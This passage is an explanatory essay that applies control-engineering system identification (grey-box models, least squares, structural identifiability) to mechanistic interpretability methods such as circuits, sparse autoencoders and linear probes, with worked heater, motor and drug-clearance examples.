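# What system identification teaches about partial models of neural networks

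## System identification and the models people build of neural networks

System identification is the branch of control engineering that builds mathematical models of systems from measurements of their inputs and outputs. Engineers use it when they cannot derive a complete model of a system, such as an aircraft wing or a distillation column, from physics. Often they know some of the equations and estimate the rest from data, which gives a grey-box model. The result is usually also a partial model, which describes only some of the system's mechanisms or holds only under some operating conditions.

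Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained neural networks, also build partial models. These include diagrams of the few components behind one behaviour, dictionaries of the concepts a network represents, and short algorithms that a network may be carrying out. Control engineers have spent almost seventy years working out when to trust an incomplete model, and much, but not all, of what they found applies to these models.

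### The identification loop

Ljung, in *Perspectives on System Identification*, gives the homely example of an immersion heater warming some water. The water and heater together are the system. The engineer sets the voltage, which is the input, and reads a thermometer, which gives the output. Anything else that affects the water, and that the engineer neither sets nor measures, is a disturbance: a draught, say, or flicker in the mains supply. The state is the information about the present that, together with the future inputs, suffices to predict the future. Here it is the water's temperature. Since the heater's power goes with the square of the voltage, a simple model is

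$$x(t+1) = x(t) + a\,u(t)^2 - b\,\big(x(t) - x_{\text{room}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the temperature of the water, $u$ the voltage and $x_{\text{room}}$ the temperature of the room. The fixed numbers $a$ and $b$, for the strength of the heating and the rate of heat loss, are the parameters.

Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, write the general case as

$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t), u(t), w(t)\big), \qquad y(t) = h\big(x(t), u(t)\big) + v(t)$$

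with $y$ for the measured output and two kinds of noise. Measurement noise, $v$, blurs the thermometer reading and leaves the water alone. Process noise, $w$, changes what the system does next, and it can be awkward. If the mains flicker adds $w$ to the voltage, the heating goes with $(u+w)^2 = u^2 + 2uw + w^2$. Flicker that averages zero still leaves a positive $w^2$ behind, so the water ends up warmer than the nominal voltage predicts, and the middle term makes the size of the disturbance depend on the input.

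The work itself has four parts. The engineer designs an experiment and collects data, chooses a set of candidate models, picks a method for selecting one of them, and then checks the result. The experiment has to cover the conditions in which someone will use the model, because every model is an approximation and the experiment affects which aspects of the system it approximates well. The set of candidates is the model structure. For the heater it is the equation above with every possible pair of values for $a$ and $b$, and the usual shorthand for the whole list of parameters is $\theta$. To choose among the candidates, engineers most often use least squares:

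$$\hat{\theta}_N = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \big\| y(t) - \hat{y}(t\,|\,\theta) \big\|^2$$

Here $y(t)$ is the measurement at time $t$, and $\hat{y}(t\,|\,\theta)$ is the model's output at that time when its parameters are $\theta$. The difference between them is the residual. We choose the $\theta$ that gives the smallest sum of the $N$ squared residuals. Because of the squaring, one miss of two degrees adds as much to the sum as four misses of one degree. If the model predicts one step ahead and its errors follow a Gaussian distribution, this $\theta$ is also the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the value that makes the observed data most probable. Without those assumptions, the formula still defines how close the model's output is to the measurements.

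The last step is validation. Schoukens and Ljung ask whether the model solves the problem and whether it conflicts with the data or with prior knowledge. Ljung warns against being impressed by a good fit to the data used for estimation, since a flexible enough model structure will fit almost anything. Often the model fails validation. Suppose the engineer had written $u$ where the heater equation has $u^2$. No value of $a$ would then fit both low and high voltages, and more measurements would not help. This is structural model error, and the engineer has to choose a different model structure to fix it. In other cases the data held too little information, and the engineer needs a new experiment. Either way the engineer goes back to an earlier step, which is why engineers call the procedure a loop.

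### Origins, and the colours of boxes

Lotfi Zadeh named the field in 1956. Åström and Eykhoff (1970), in *System Identification*, complained that it looked "more like a bag of tricks than a unified subject". They started from Zadeh's later definition of identification as finding, from input and output, a member of a specified class of systems "to which the system under test is equivalent". Under this definition, the investigator must choose the class of models, the class of inputs, and what "equivalent" means. Åström and Eykhoff counted two models as equivalent if they had the same loss, and then asked whether the best model is unique and whether its uniqueness depends on the inputs.

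A 1965 paper by Karl Johan Åström and Torsten Bohlin laid out the approach of minimising prediction errors. Lennart Ljung's work, which led to a standard textbook in 1987, separated the choice of model structure from the choice of criterion. From about 1976, control engineers largely gave up looking for the true system and began to look for the best approximation within a chosen class. Ljung summarised this attitude by saying that one should "not strive for the truth, but for reasonable approximations". Anyone who builds partial models on purpose has to adopt a similar attitude.

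Models are called white-box, grey-box or black-box according to how much the investigator assumes in advance. A white-box model comes entirely from first principles, with $a$ and $b$ calculated from the heater's resistance, the mass of water and the insulation. A grey-box model keeps the heater equation and estimates $a$ and $b$ from data. Ljung distinguishes several shades of grey, which matter when choosing a model structure. A black-box model drops the physics and fits a flexible function that predicts the next temperature from past voltages and temperatures. Neural networks are a popular kind of black-box model among engineers, and Ljung calls them "a flexible way of parameterizing arbitrary hypersurfaces". In interpretability, the network is instead the system under study.

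### What there is to model in a neural network

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that training has fixed, and passes a new list on. The numbers that a unit or layer produces for a given input are its activations. Today's language models mostly use a design called the transformer, which works on tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. At each token's position the model keeps a long vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

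$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \big(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\big)$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input. The attention term is itself a sum over attention heads, small units that carry information from one position to another. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Since the whole thing is a sum, a researcher can credit parts of the final vector to particular components.

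A circuit is a subgraph of these components and connections that is said to produce a given behaviour. The standard example is repetition, where a language model tends to predict C after the tokens A B C A B. In a small two-layer transformer without MLPs, two kinds of attention head are enough for this. The first copies some information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also carries information about B. The second, called an induction head, matches the current B against that information and so attends to C.

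Components do not always make good units of description. A single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers look for features instead, typically directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to find them. It rewrites an activation vector $h$ as $Dz$, where $D$ is a large learned dictionary and $z$ says how much of each entry to use, by minimising the average of

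$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the least-squares criterion again. The second term, whose weight $\lambda$ the researcher chooses, pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, so only a few dictionary items describe each activation.

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing its activation. In ablation, they replace it with zero or an average, and in patching, they replace it with its value from a run on another input. They measure the effect as the drop in a score, such as the probability of the correct next token, from the normal run to the altered one. Similar replacements outside a circuit help measure its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour.

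Causal abstraction has a stronger requirement, that interventions on an algorithm and on the matching parts of the network have matching effects. Suppose we hypothesize that a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two. We run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. Then, in the first run, we replace the activation that supposedly holds the partial sum with its value from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 12.

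### A system with nothing hidden

A researcher with a copy of a network has far more access than the engineer at the water tank, who has only a voltage and a noisy thermometer. The researcher can see the exact value of every weight, read or overwrite any activation, and repeat a run exactly once the random choice of output tokens is fixed or switched off. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that biological systems allow no such access. Someone who can reach a commercial model only through its text interface doesn't have it either. In the engineer's terms, the network itself is already a perfect white-box model, with zero residuals.

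Nobody can read a neural network's full description, and researchers lack a shorter, higher-level one, which Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call a "succinct algorithmic process". They add that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation and often produces interpretations ad hoc. Åström and Eykhoff said something similar about system identification in 1970.

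The tank's residual mixes noise with structural error, and engineers need statistics to tell the two apart. In the network, nothing is hidden and both $w$ and $v$ are zero, so any residual on a given prompt comes from error in the partial model. The choice of prompts still matters, because a researcher can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, and a partial model that fits one set may fail on the next.

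The engineering field closest to interpretability is probably model reduction, which starts from a large accurate model and looks for a smaller one. Ljung treats it as closely related to system identification, but without the step of estimating from data. He identifies approximating a nonlinear system with a simpler nonlinear model as the hardest case, and this is the case interpretability researchers face. Their routine still resembles the identification loop. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as decomposing the network, describing what the parts do, testing the descriptions, and returning to an earlier step when a test fails.

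### Where the vocabularies match

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), written by a control engineer, treats a trained feedforward network (one in which signals pass once from the first layer to the last) as a nonlinear state-space system and linearises it around an operating point. For a transformer, the residual stream can serve as the state and the layer number as time. But each layer has its own weights, the prompt enters only at the start, and the run stops after a fixed number of steps, so much of the theory about long-run behaviour does not apply within a single pass. The other correspondences need similar reservations.

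| Control engineering | Neural network | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Plant (the system under study) | The trained network | Physics often supplies equations for a plant. Nothing comparable supplies the network's algorithm. |
| Unknown parameters | The components in a circuit, the entries in a dictionary | The weights look like the natural counterpart, but the researcher already has them. |
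| Sensor reading | Activation | A thermometer reading is noisy and has a known meaning. An activation is exact and often has no known meaning. |
| Test signal | Prompt set | An engineer can raise a voltage or its frequency by degrees. Text has no such scale. |
| Disturbance | Random choice of output tokens | The researcher can switch it off. |
| Unmodelled dynamics | Unexplained remainder | Engineers often know where the omitted behaviour lies. Interpretability researchers mostly do not. |

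The last row is the most likely to mislead. Unmodelled dynamics are the real behaviour that a plant model leaves out, such as fast wing vibrations in a model meant for slow manoeuvres. An engineer can often avoid the frequencies where they matter. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance, and that components outside it may handle edge cases. A reader can't tell from the percentage alone whether the missing 20–40% comes from small inaccuracies spread over all prompts or from a second mechanism that takes over on a few of them.

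### Knowing the mechanism and naming its parts

Knowing a system's complete mechanism would still not settle what to call its parts. System identification inspired Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, to write about this problem on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. He distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is the full map from inputs to outputs. White-box knowledge is the algorithm, with its modules and the arrows between them but no names for the modules. Structured white-box knowledge also includes the names, which identify the modules that hold the beliefs, hold the preferences and select actions.

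Armstrong claims that full knowledge at one level leaves the next undetermined. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, since one can always add a module that does nothing. Engineers choose among them according to the model's purpose or restrict the class of models beforehand, and a preference for simple algorithms also helps. Naming the parts of an algorithm is harder. Swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" leaves the shape of the diagram unchanged. One can also redraw the boundaries so that the action selector contains nearly the whole agent and the other two modules only pass signals along. Armstrong argues that this absurd diagram is simpler than a sensible one, because nobody has to specify where the modules end, so a preference for simplicity selects it. It helps to assume more about what the names mean, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. The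 investigator has to supply such assumptions, because they can't be learned by observing the agent.

One commenter argued that good modules make a description shorter. In hockey, for example, the teams change ends after the first period, and the game is much easier to describe to someone who knows what each team wants. The reply was that the modules that shorten a program are unlikely to be the ones that separate preferences from everything else. A more fundamental objection was that perhaps the algorithm contains only quantities $a, b, c, d$, and "preferences" is some function $f(a,b,c,d)$ that onlookers compute and the agent never does, in which case no module deserves the label. The reply to this was that preferences are indeed a way for people to interpret the agent, but some labellings may still be clearer or more useful than others.

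For neural networks, the weights give the exact algorithm, which seems to close the first of Armstrong's gaps, but the gap remains for any shorter description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports several circuits that replicate the same behaviour and several interpretations of one circuit. The objection about labels also applies in practice. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. A probe for "preferences" might succeed only because the probe itself computes $f$. Its success would show that the information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Intervention gives stronger evidence. If overwriting the activation changes behaviour in the way a changed preference would, the label refers to something the computation depends on, though it may be one of several such things. Barez and colleagues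 make this point about refusal. A direction in the residual stream can steer a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but it may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

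## Choosing how much structure to assume

Before fitting a model, an engineer has to decide which parts to fix and which to estimate from data. Schoukens and Ljung divide the range from white-box to black-box models into finer categories.

| Grade | What the engineer fixes | What the data supply | Cost | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow-white | Every equation and constant, from first principles | Nothing | Long, laborious modelling | Mistakes in the physics pass straight into the predictions |
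| Off-white | Every equation | Some physical constants | Almost as much modelling as snow-white | Mistakes in the equations distort the estimated constants |
| Smoke-grey | A rough form, from informal physical reasoning | Combinations of constants | Some thought about the physics | Without the right transformation of the data, no choice of constants fits |
| Steel-grey (linearised) | Linearity near an operating point | The coefficients | Low, with standard tools | The model fails away from that point |
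| Slate-grey (block-oriented) | A diagram of linear blocks and fixed curves | The contents of the blocks | Much preparation to find the diagram and good starting values | Parallel branches and feedback make estimation hard |
| Black | A flexible family of functions | Everything else | Carefully chosen data | The model reflects the data set and may miss what is intrinsic to the system |

There is also a pit-black grade, which has no formula. To predict the next output, the engineer looks up similar situations in the records and averages what followed. The shades indicate how much is known about the mechanism, and a darker model can still be more accurate than a lighter one.

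### A motor and a heater

Off-white and smoke-grey modelling sometimes lead to the same equation. Take a DC motor with no load on its shaft. The applied voltage $u$ drives a current $i$ through a winding of resistance $R$, against a back voltage that grows with the speed $\omega$. The current produces a torque, friction uses up part of it, and the rest accelerates the rotor:

$$u = Ri + k\omega, \qquad J\dot{\omega} = ki - f\omega$$

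Here $k$ is the motor constant, $J$ the rotor's moment of inertia and $f$ the friction coefficient. Eliminating the current gives

$$\dot{\omega} = \alpha\,\omega + \beta\,u, \qquad \alpha = -\frac{1}{J}\left(\frac{k^2}{R} + f\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{k}{RJ}$$

A smoke-grey modeller skips the derivation, notices that the voltage must be a linear combination of speed and acceleration, and writes down the left-hand equation with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ unknown. As Schoukens and Ljung point out, this loses nothing, because records of voltage and shaft angle determine only the two combined constants. A motor with twice the resistance, half the friction and half the inertia would respond to every voltage in the same way. Anyone who wants $R$ has to measure it separately.

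The immersion heater warms the water at a rate proportional to the square of the voltage. If an engineer fits a linear model from voltage to temperature at 100 volts, it will predict that 200 volts heats the water twice as fast, when the true factor is four. Refitting the model at 200 volts doubles its heating coefficient, although the heater has not changed. If the engineer uses the squared voltage as the input instead, an ordinary linear model fits at every voltage. Schoukens and Ljung call the example trivial but recommend keeping it in mind, because many identification attempts have failed because they lacked such a step. An engineer who missed the square could still use a slate-grey model, which applies an unknown curve to the voltage and then a linear model of the tank, but would have to estimate the parabola from the data.

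In a close parallel from interpretability, researchers trained a network on records of the board game Othello, then trained linear probes to read the piece on each square from the network's activations. The probes reached 99% accuracy when the pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours". With the labels "black" and "white", they reached only 62–75%, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), and that result alone might suggest that the network stores the board in some non-linear way. The repair is the same as for the heater, except that it transforms the output rather than the input. The new labels make sense in hindsight because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is, but no law supplied them in advance, whereas the law of electrical power supplies the square for the heater.

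### Where partial models of networks fall on the scale

A hypothesised algorithm aligned to activations is off-white, at least in form. The researcher writes out every step, such as adding two numbers and then a third, and asks the data only where in the network each intermediate result sits. One method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation $R$ of the activations for this purpose. Lee and colleagues write its intervention as

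$$h_b \;\mapsto\; R^{\top}\big[(I-\Pi)\,R\,h_b + \Pi\,R\,h_s\big]$$

where $h_b$ is the activation in the run under study, $h_s$ is the activation in a second run, and $\Pi$ keeps a few coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The formula takes those few rotated coordinates from the second run and leaves the others alone. The researcher adjusts $R$ until the output changes as the algorithm says it should. These are complete equations with unknown constants, hence off-white. But the equations are a guess, and there are a lot of constants. Picking out a ten-dimensional subspace of 1,000 activations means setting 9,900 free numbers, against two for the heater. With that much freedom, a search may find a good alignment for a wrong algorithm.

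A circuit is a block diagram, so it belongs with the slate-grey models. An engineer chooses how the blocks are connected and estimates what is in them, whereas an interpretability researcher knows the blocks exactly, from the weights, and has to find out which of them matter. Either kind of model can match a system's behavior without explaining it. With enough parallel branches, a block-oriented model can approximate any system whose memory of past inputs fades, whether or not the blocks correspond to anything real. Similarly, a circuit that includes every component reproduces the network perfectly but explains nothing. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the circuit's size is reported with it.

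A linearisation of a network around one input is steel-grey by definition. It is cleaner than an engineer's linear model because a researcher can differentiate the network exactly. Engineers usually assume a linear model and fit it to data, so its coefficients depend on the test signal.

A linear probe belongs near the black end of the scale, though it may look steel-grey too, because the scale measures knowledge of the mechanism and a probe contains almost none. The researcher supplies labelled examples and fits the weights to them. Prior knowledge enters through the choice of label, which in the Othello work determined whether a linear probe could recover the board state accurately.

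Learned feature dictionaries are also black-box models. The researcher sets the dictionary's size and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and assumes that activations are sums of entries. The entries are learned from the data, and the researcher names them afterwards. But a black-box model can still contain strong implicit assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that the design of a sparse autoencoder's encoder restricts the shape of the region in which each feature can be active. Each design therefore builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged, and it works only where the activations fit that assumption.

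### Ranking hidden units by controllability and observability

The control engineer's proposal in *From Black-Box to White-Box* carries a steel-grey method over to networks almost unchanged. It takes one input $x^*$, collects the activations of all hidden units in a vector $h$, and considers small changes around that point:

$$\delta h \approx B\,\delta x, \qquad \delta y \approx C\,\delta h$$

The matrix $B$ holds the sensitivity of each hidden unit to each input, and $C$ the sensitivity of the output to each hidden unit. From these come two further matrices, called Gramians, and a set of numbers $\sigma_i$:

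$$W_C = BB^{\top}, \qquad W_O = C^{\top}C, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i(W_C W_O)}$$

The diagonal of $W_C$ measures how easily the input moves each unit (controllability), and the diagonal of $W_O$ measures how strongly each unit moves the output (observability). Their product has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$. The $\sigma_i$ are the corresponding Hankel singular values, which engineers use to decide what to drop from a large linear model. In its simplest form, the importance of unit $j$ is $\sum_i \sigma_i v_{i,j}^2$.

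A test of this approach used two toy networks with four and six hidden units and hand-picked weights. In the six-unit network, the two Hankel values were 0.198 and 0.003, so one direction accounted for nearly all the local behaviour. At a second input, where the units respond weakly, the larger value fell to 0.060 and the importance shifted to other units.

The paper acknowledges that the analysis is local and static, and that the full matrices would be far too big for a language model. Its equations have other limits. The nonzero eigenvalues of $W_C W_O$ are also those of $(CB)^{\top}(CB)$, and $CB$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the input. The Hankel values therefore give no information about the hidden units beyond what that derivative gives. The matrix $C$ includes only direct effects on the output, so every unit before the last hidden layer gets an observability of zero,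 however much it affects the output through later layers. In the network with a single input, the only relevant eigenvector is proportional to $B$, so units are ranked only by their squared sensitivity to the input, and a unit could rank first without affecting the output at all.

To cover more than one operating point, engineers fit several linear models and blend them according to a measured condition, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude. Nobody knows what the corresponding condition would be for a prompt, so someone who linearises a language model at a thousand prompts has no rule for combining the resulting models on a new prompt.

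### What a prior buys, and what a wrong one costs

A prior is an assumption that goes into a model before the data do. Malani, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), in *Some of the variables, some of the parameters, some of the times*, show what a correct one is worth, using a simulated chemical reactor:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + r, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + H\,r - c\,x_2$$

Here $x_1$ is the fraction of the chemical that has reacted, $x_2$ the temperature, $r$ the reaction rate, $H$ the heat the reaction releases and $c$ the strength of the cooling. In the black-box version, a small neural network learned both right-hand sides. In the grey-box version, the researchers fixed these mass and energy balances, and the network learned only $r$.

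All the training data came from one pair of values for $H$ and $c$. Since neither affects $r$, Malani and colleagues could change both in the known equations and predict when a different reactor would run steadily and when it would oscillate. The predictions stayed close to the true behavior well beyond the training values. The black box has no $H$ or $c$ to change. Within the training range, the grey box predicted trajectories no better than the black box, with an error of 0.0099 against the black box's 0.0079, so tests in that range alone would have shown little benefit from including the physics.

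A prior can also reduce the amount of data needed, because it leaves fewer unknowns to estimate. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which networks with built-in physics matched unstructured ones while using much less training data. The paper distinguishes three ways to impose a property: build it into the model's form, penalise departures from it, or make it a hard constraint on the fit. A standard sparse autoencoder builds linearity into its form and encourages sparsity with a penalty.

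When a prior is wrong, the error often ends up in the parameters, where it is hard to notice. The heating coefficient that doubled with the voltage is a small example. Donati, Mammarella and colleagues (2025), in *Combining off-white and sparse black models in multi-step physics-based systems identification*, prove an upper bound on the error in a model's physical constants. Even without noise, the bound grows with the dynamics that the model fails to account for.

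Something similar happens with the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), sparse autoencoders implicitly assume that the concepts at one token are unrelated to those at the next, and that every token needs the same number of concepts. Real text violates both assumptions. It violates the first, for example, when a story stays about a harbour for pages. The paper finds that the mismatch can cause feature splitting, in which one broad feature breaks into several narrow ones. A researcher could easily mistake these narrow features for structure in the network.

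### Priors that are still hypotheses

When a reactor model fits badly, engineers look for a leak, a faulty sensor or a second reaction, because they trust the conservation of energy. Interpretability's priors are less well established. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists four that researchers often leave unstated: features correspond to directions, features and circuits sit in particular components, each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs, and complex computations consist of simpler modules. Theory has yet to establish when these hold, so when a dictionary or a circuit fits badly, the prior itself may be wrong.

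The survey by Lee and colleagues lists linear representations of sentiment, geographical coordinates, grammatical number and many other features. It also lists exceptions. Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in an addition on a spiral. For relations that rarely appear in the training data, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, researchers found no linear form. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but defends directions as useful approximations for some features.

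The weaker claim, that some features are linear, is close to irrefutable, because one can always reply that a counterexample was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues propose to fix the network, the layer, the feature, the data set and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and then to ask whether any $W$ and $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Wh + b,\; y)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $h$ is the activation, $y$ the true value of the feature and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong reading. This version can fail. If it holds, the feature is readable at that layer, though, as with any probe, the network need not use it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) removes one possible objection to linear features, that they would run out of room. Even if a network both stores and reads its features linearly, their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

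**Sparsity.** In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) derived testable predictions from the sparse linear picture. They proved that if activations are sums of a few entries from one large dictionary, a small learned dictionary should recover the most common entries, and larger ones should keep these and add more. The proof assumes a suitable sparsity setting and reasonably varied data. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector.

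About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 reappeared in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. Principal component analysis, an older way to find directions, mostly gave no overlap and never more than 15%. Some broad features vanished at intermediate sizes and came back at larger ones, as the theory predicts. These results are the best recent support for the sparse prior, although training runs that differ only in their random starting point still produce somewhat different dictionaries. The results come from embedding models. Activations inside text-generating models, where researchers usually look for circuits, may behave differently.

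**Modularity.** In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect. On average, tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The separation varied by domain. Disrupting language neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by less than half a point, but disrupting physical-reasoning neurons lowered it by 4.1 points, compared with 16.0 within physical reasoning. GPT-2, an older model that cannot do the reasoning tasks, showed only a split between language and everything else.

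Whether a network looks modular may also depend on how the researcher describes it. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on several tasks and tested whether damage to one part could impair one task while sparing another, and the reverse. In networks with one common type of unit, the score for this separation was 0.00 when the parts had to be sets of individual units. It rose to 0.37 when they allowed rotated axes, and to 0.47 with more general linear combinations. A researcher who considered only single units would have concluded that these networks had no modules. The researcher can also choose the number of modules. In *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026), a method set to find ten modules in a language model returned one for writing. When set to find twenty,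 it returned separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing.

### Making the choice

The first step is to decide what the model is for and which conditions it must cover, because these determine how good it has to be. Schoukens and Ljung advise modelling only the situations that matter for the application, and using a nonlinear model only when there is evidence that a linear one is inadequate. In one of their examples, nonlinear effects account for about 10% of an oscillator's output when it is shaken gently, but dominate the output when it is shaken hard. A linear model is good enough if the oscillator will only be shaken gently and errors of 10% are acceptable. Someone modelling a language model would similarly specify a behaviour, a set of prompts and a tolerable error.

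The next step is to pick the simplest structure whose pattern of errors would show which assumption is wrong. A very large dictionary is a poor place to start because it can fit most things roughly. Suppose a researcher wants to find how a model represents the days of the week. The simplest structure is a single direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7. Suppose the activations actually place the days evenly around a circle and hold no other information about them. The best linear fit then puts Monday at 3 and Sunday at 5, both two days out, while no other day is out by more than 0.8. The errors are largest where the week wraps around, which is a good reason to add a second dimension. If the researcher replaces the day number $d$ with two labels, $\cos(2\pi d/7)$ and $\sin(2\pi d/7)$, the linear fit becomes exact, much as it did when the engineer squared the voltage.

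The researcher should be able to write down a reason for every later addition, such as a pattern in the errors, a known fact about the system or a requirement of the intended use. A probe may be enough for someone who only wants to detect mentions of Sunday. Someone who wants to change the model's answers has to show that the network computes with the circle, which justifies the extra work of an aligned algorithm. A slightly better score is a weak reason to add a component, because each one brings new unknowns that the data may not determine.

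## Checking which parameters any data could reveal

Before adding a component, an engineer should check that some experiment could determine its parameters. The DC motor model failed this check because even a perfect record of the motor's voltage and shaft angle determines only two combinations of its constants. The model lacks what Bellman and Åström (1970) called structural identifiability. In *On Structural Identifiability*, they asked how much inputs and outputs can reveal about a system's internal structure, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely. An engineer can often answer both questions on paper, before collecting any data.

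The test assumes ideal conditions: a noise-free record of unlimited length, and a model structure that really does contain the system. Write $y(t;\theta)$ for the output when the parameters are $\theta$, and collect every setting that would produce the same output:

$$I(\theta) = \{\theta' : y(t;\theta') = y(t;\theta)\ \text{for all times } t \text{ and all permitted inputs}\}$$

*Model structures and structural identifiability* (Whyte, 2020) defines a model structure as globally identifiable if, for almost every $\theta$, $I(\theta)$ contains only $\theta$ itself. The structure is locally identifiable if $I(\theta)$ consists of separate points, and unidentifiable if $I(\theta)$ is a continuum. Identifiability does not guarantee good estimates from real data, but without it, better data from the same experiments will not help. Jacquez and Greif (1985) stress that identifiability belongs to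 a model together with particular experiments, and that "system identifiability" is therefore a confusing name. The same system may be identifiable with another sensor.

### One compartment with two exits

Suppose a drug leaves the blood through the liver at rate $k_1$ and through the kidneys at rate $k_2$. Let $x$ be the amount in the blood, $u$ the rate of infusion and $V$ the volume of fluid that the drug spreads through. A blood test measures the concentration $y$:

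$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -(k_1+k_2)\,x + u, \qquad y = \frac{x}{V}$$

After a single injection of a known dose $D$, the concentration is

$$y(t) = \frac{D}{V}\,e^{-(k_1+k_2)t}$$

The starting height gives $V$ and the speed of decay gives $k_1+k_2$. No other schedule of infusions can separate the two rates, because they enter the equation only through their sum. A patient with $k_1=0.3$ and $k_2=0.1$ per hour has the same blood curve as one with the rates reversed, and the drug's half-life is 1.7 hours in both. If their kidneys fail, the half-life rises to 2.3 hours in the first patient and 6.9 in the second. Whyte describes a real case of this kind, in which two sets of parameters fitted a patient's counts of malignant cells equally well but predicted substantially different counts after a reduction in exposure to carcinogens.

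A second sensor, placed on the kidneys' outflow, makes it possible to find both $k_1$ and $k_2$. It measures $y_2 = k_2x$, so $y_2/y = k_2V$. Since $V$ is already known, this ratio gives $k_2$, and subtracting $k_2$ from the known sum $k_1 + k_2$ gives $k_1$.

Swallowing the drug instead of injecting it gives an example of local identifiability. If the gut passes the drug to the blood at rate $a$ and the body eliminates it at a total rate $k$, the concentration is

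$$y(t) = \frac{D\,a}{V(a-k)}\left(e^{-kt}-e^{-at}\right)$$

Exchanging $a$ and $k$, and replacing $V$ with $Vk/a$, leaves this curve unchanged. Fast absorption ($a=2$), slow elimination ($k=0.5$) and a volume of 20 litres give the same curve as slow absorption ($a=0.5$), fast elimination ($k=2$) and a volume of 5 litres. Only these two sets of parameters fit the curve, so a rough idea of the volume is enough to choose between them.

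### Changing the internal coordinates

The same difficulty affects every linear model with hidden states. Take

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx$$

and describe the state with new coordinates $z = Tx$, where $T$ is any invertible matrix. Substituting $x = T^{-1}z$ gives

$$\dot{z} = TAT^{-1}z + TBu, \qquad y = CT^{-1}z$$

The matrices have changed, but every input still produces the same output. An engineer can confirm this with the transfer function, which describes how a linear system at rest responds to any input:

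$$CT^{-1}\left(sI - TAT^{-1}\right)^{-1}TB = C(sI-A)^{-1}B$$

Here $s$ is the variable of the Laplace transform, which turns differential equations into algebraic ones. Conversely, two models with the same transfer function and no superfluous states differ only by some $T$. With three states, one input and one output, the matrices hold 15 numbers. $T$ has nine free entries, which leaves six numbers for the data to determine. The eigenvalues of $A$, which set the rates of decay and oscillation, are the same for every $T$.

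Physical knowledge removes some of this freedom. In a compartment model, each state is the amount of a substance in a particular place, and many entries of $A$ are zero because no pipe or reaction connects the two corresponding places. Most choices of $T$ would mix the compartments and make some of those entries nonzero.

### Three standard tests

**Transfer-function coefficients.** For a linear model, the transfer function settles which parameters data could reveal. The engineer writes it out, cancels common factors and scales it so that the highest power of $s$ in the denominator has coefficient one. Perfect data determine the remaining coefficients and nothing more. For the injected drug, the function is $\frac{1/V}{s+k_1+k_2}$, which again gives $V$ and the sum $k_1+k_2$. Whyte works through a harder example, in which three substances convert into one another and a sensor measures only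 one. It has six unknowns (five rates and one starting amount) but only five coefficients. Infinitely many settings fit, yet one of the rates has the same value in all of them, so part of a model can be identifiable when the whole is not.

**Taylor series.** A perfect record also gives the output's value and all its derivatives at time zero, and an engineer can write each of these in terms of the parameters, even when the model is nonlinear. For the injected drug, the value is $D/V$ and the first derivative is $-(k_1+k_2)D/V$. Higher derivatives give no more information about the parameters. In a nonlinear model, it can be hard to tell whether the next derivative would give more information, and the expressions quickly become long, so the method suits small models.

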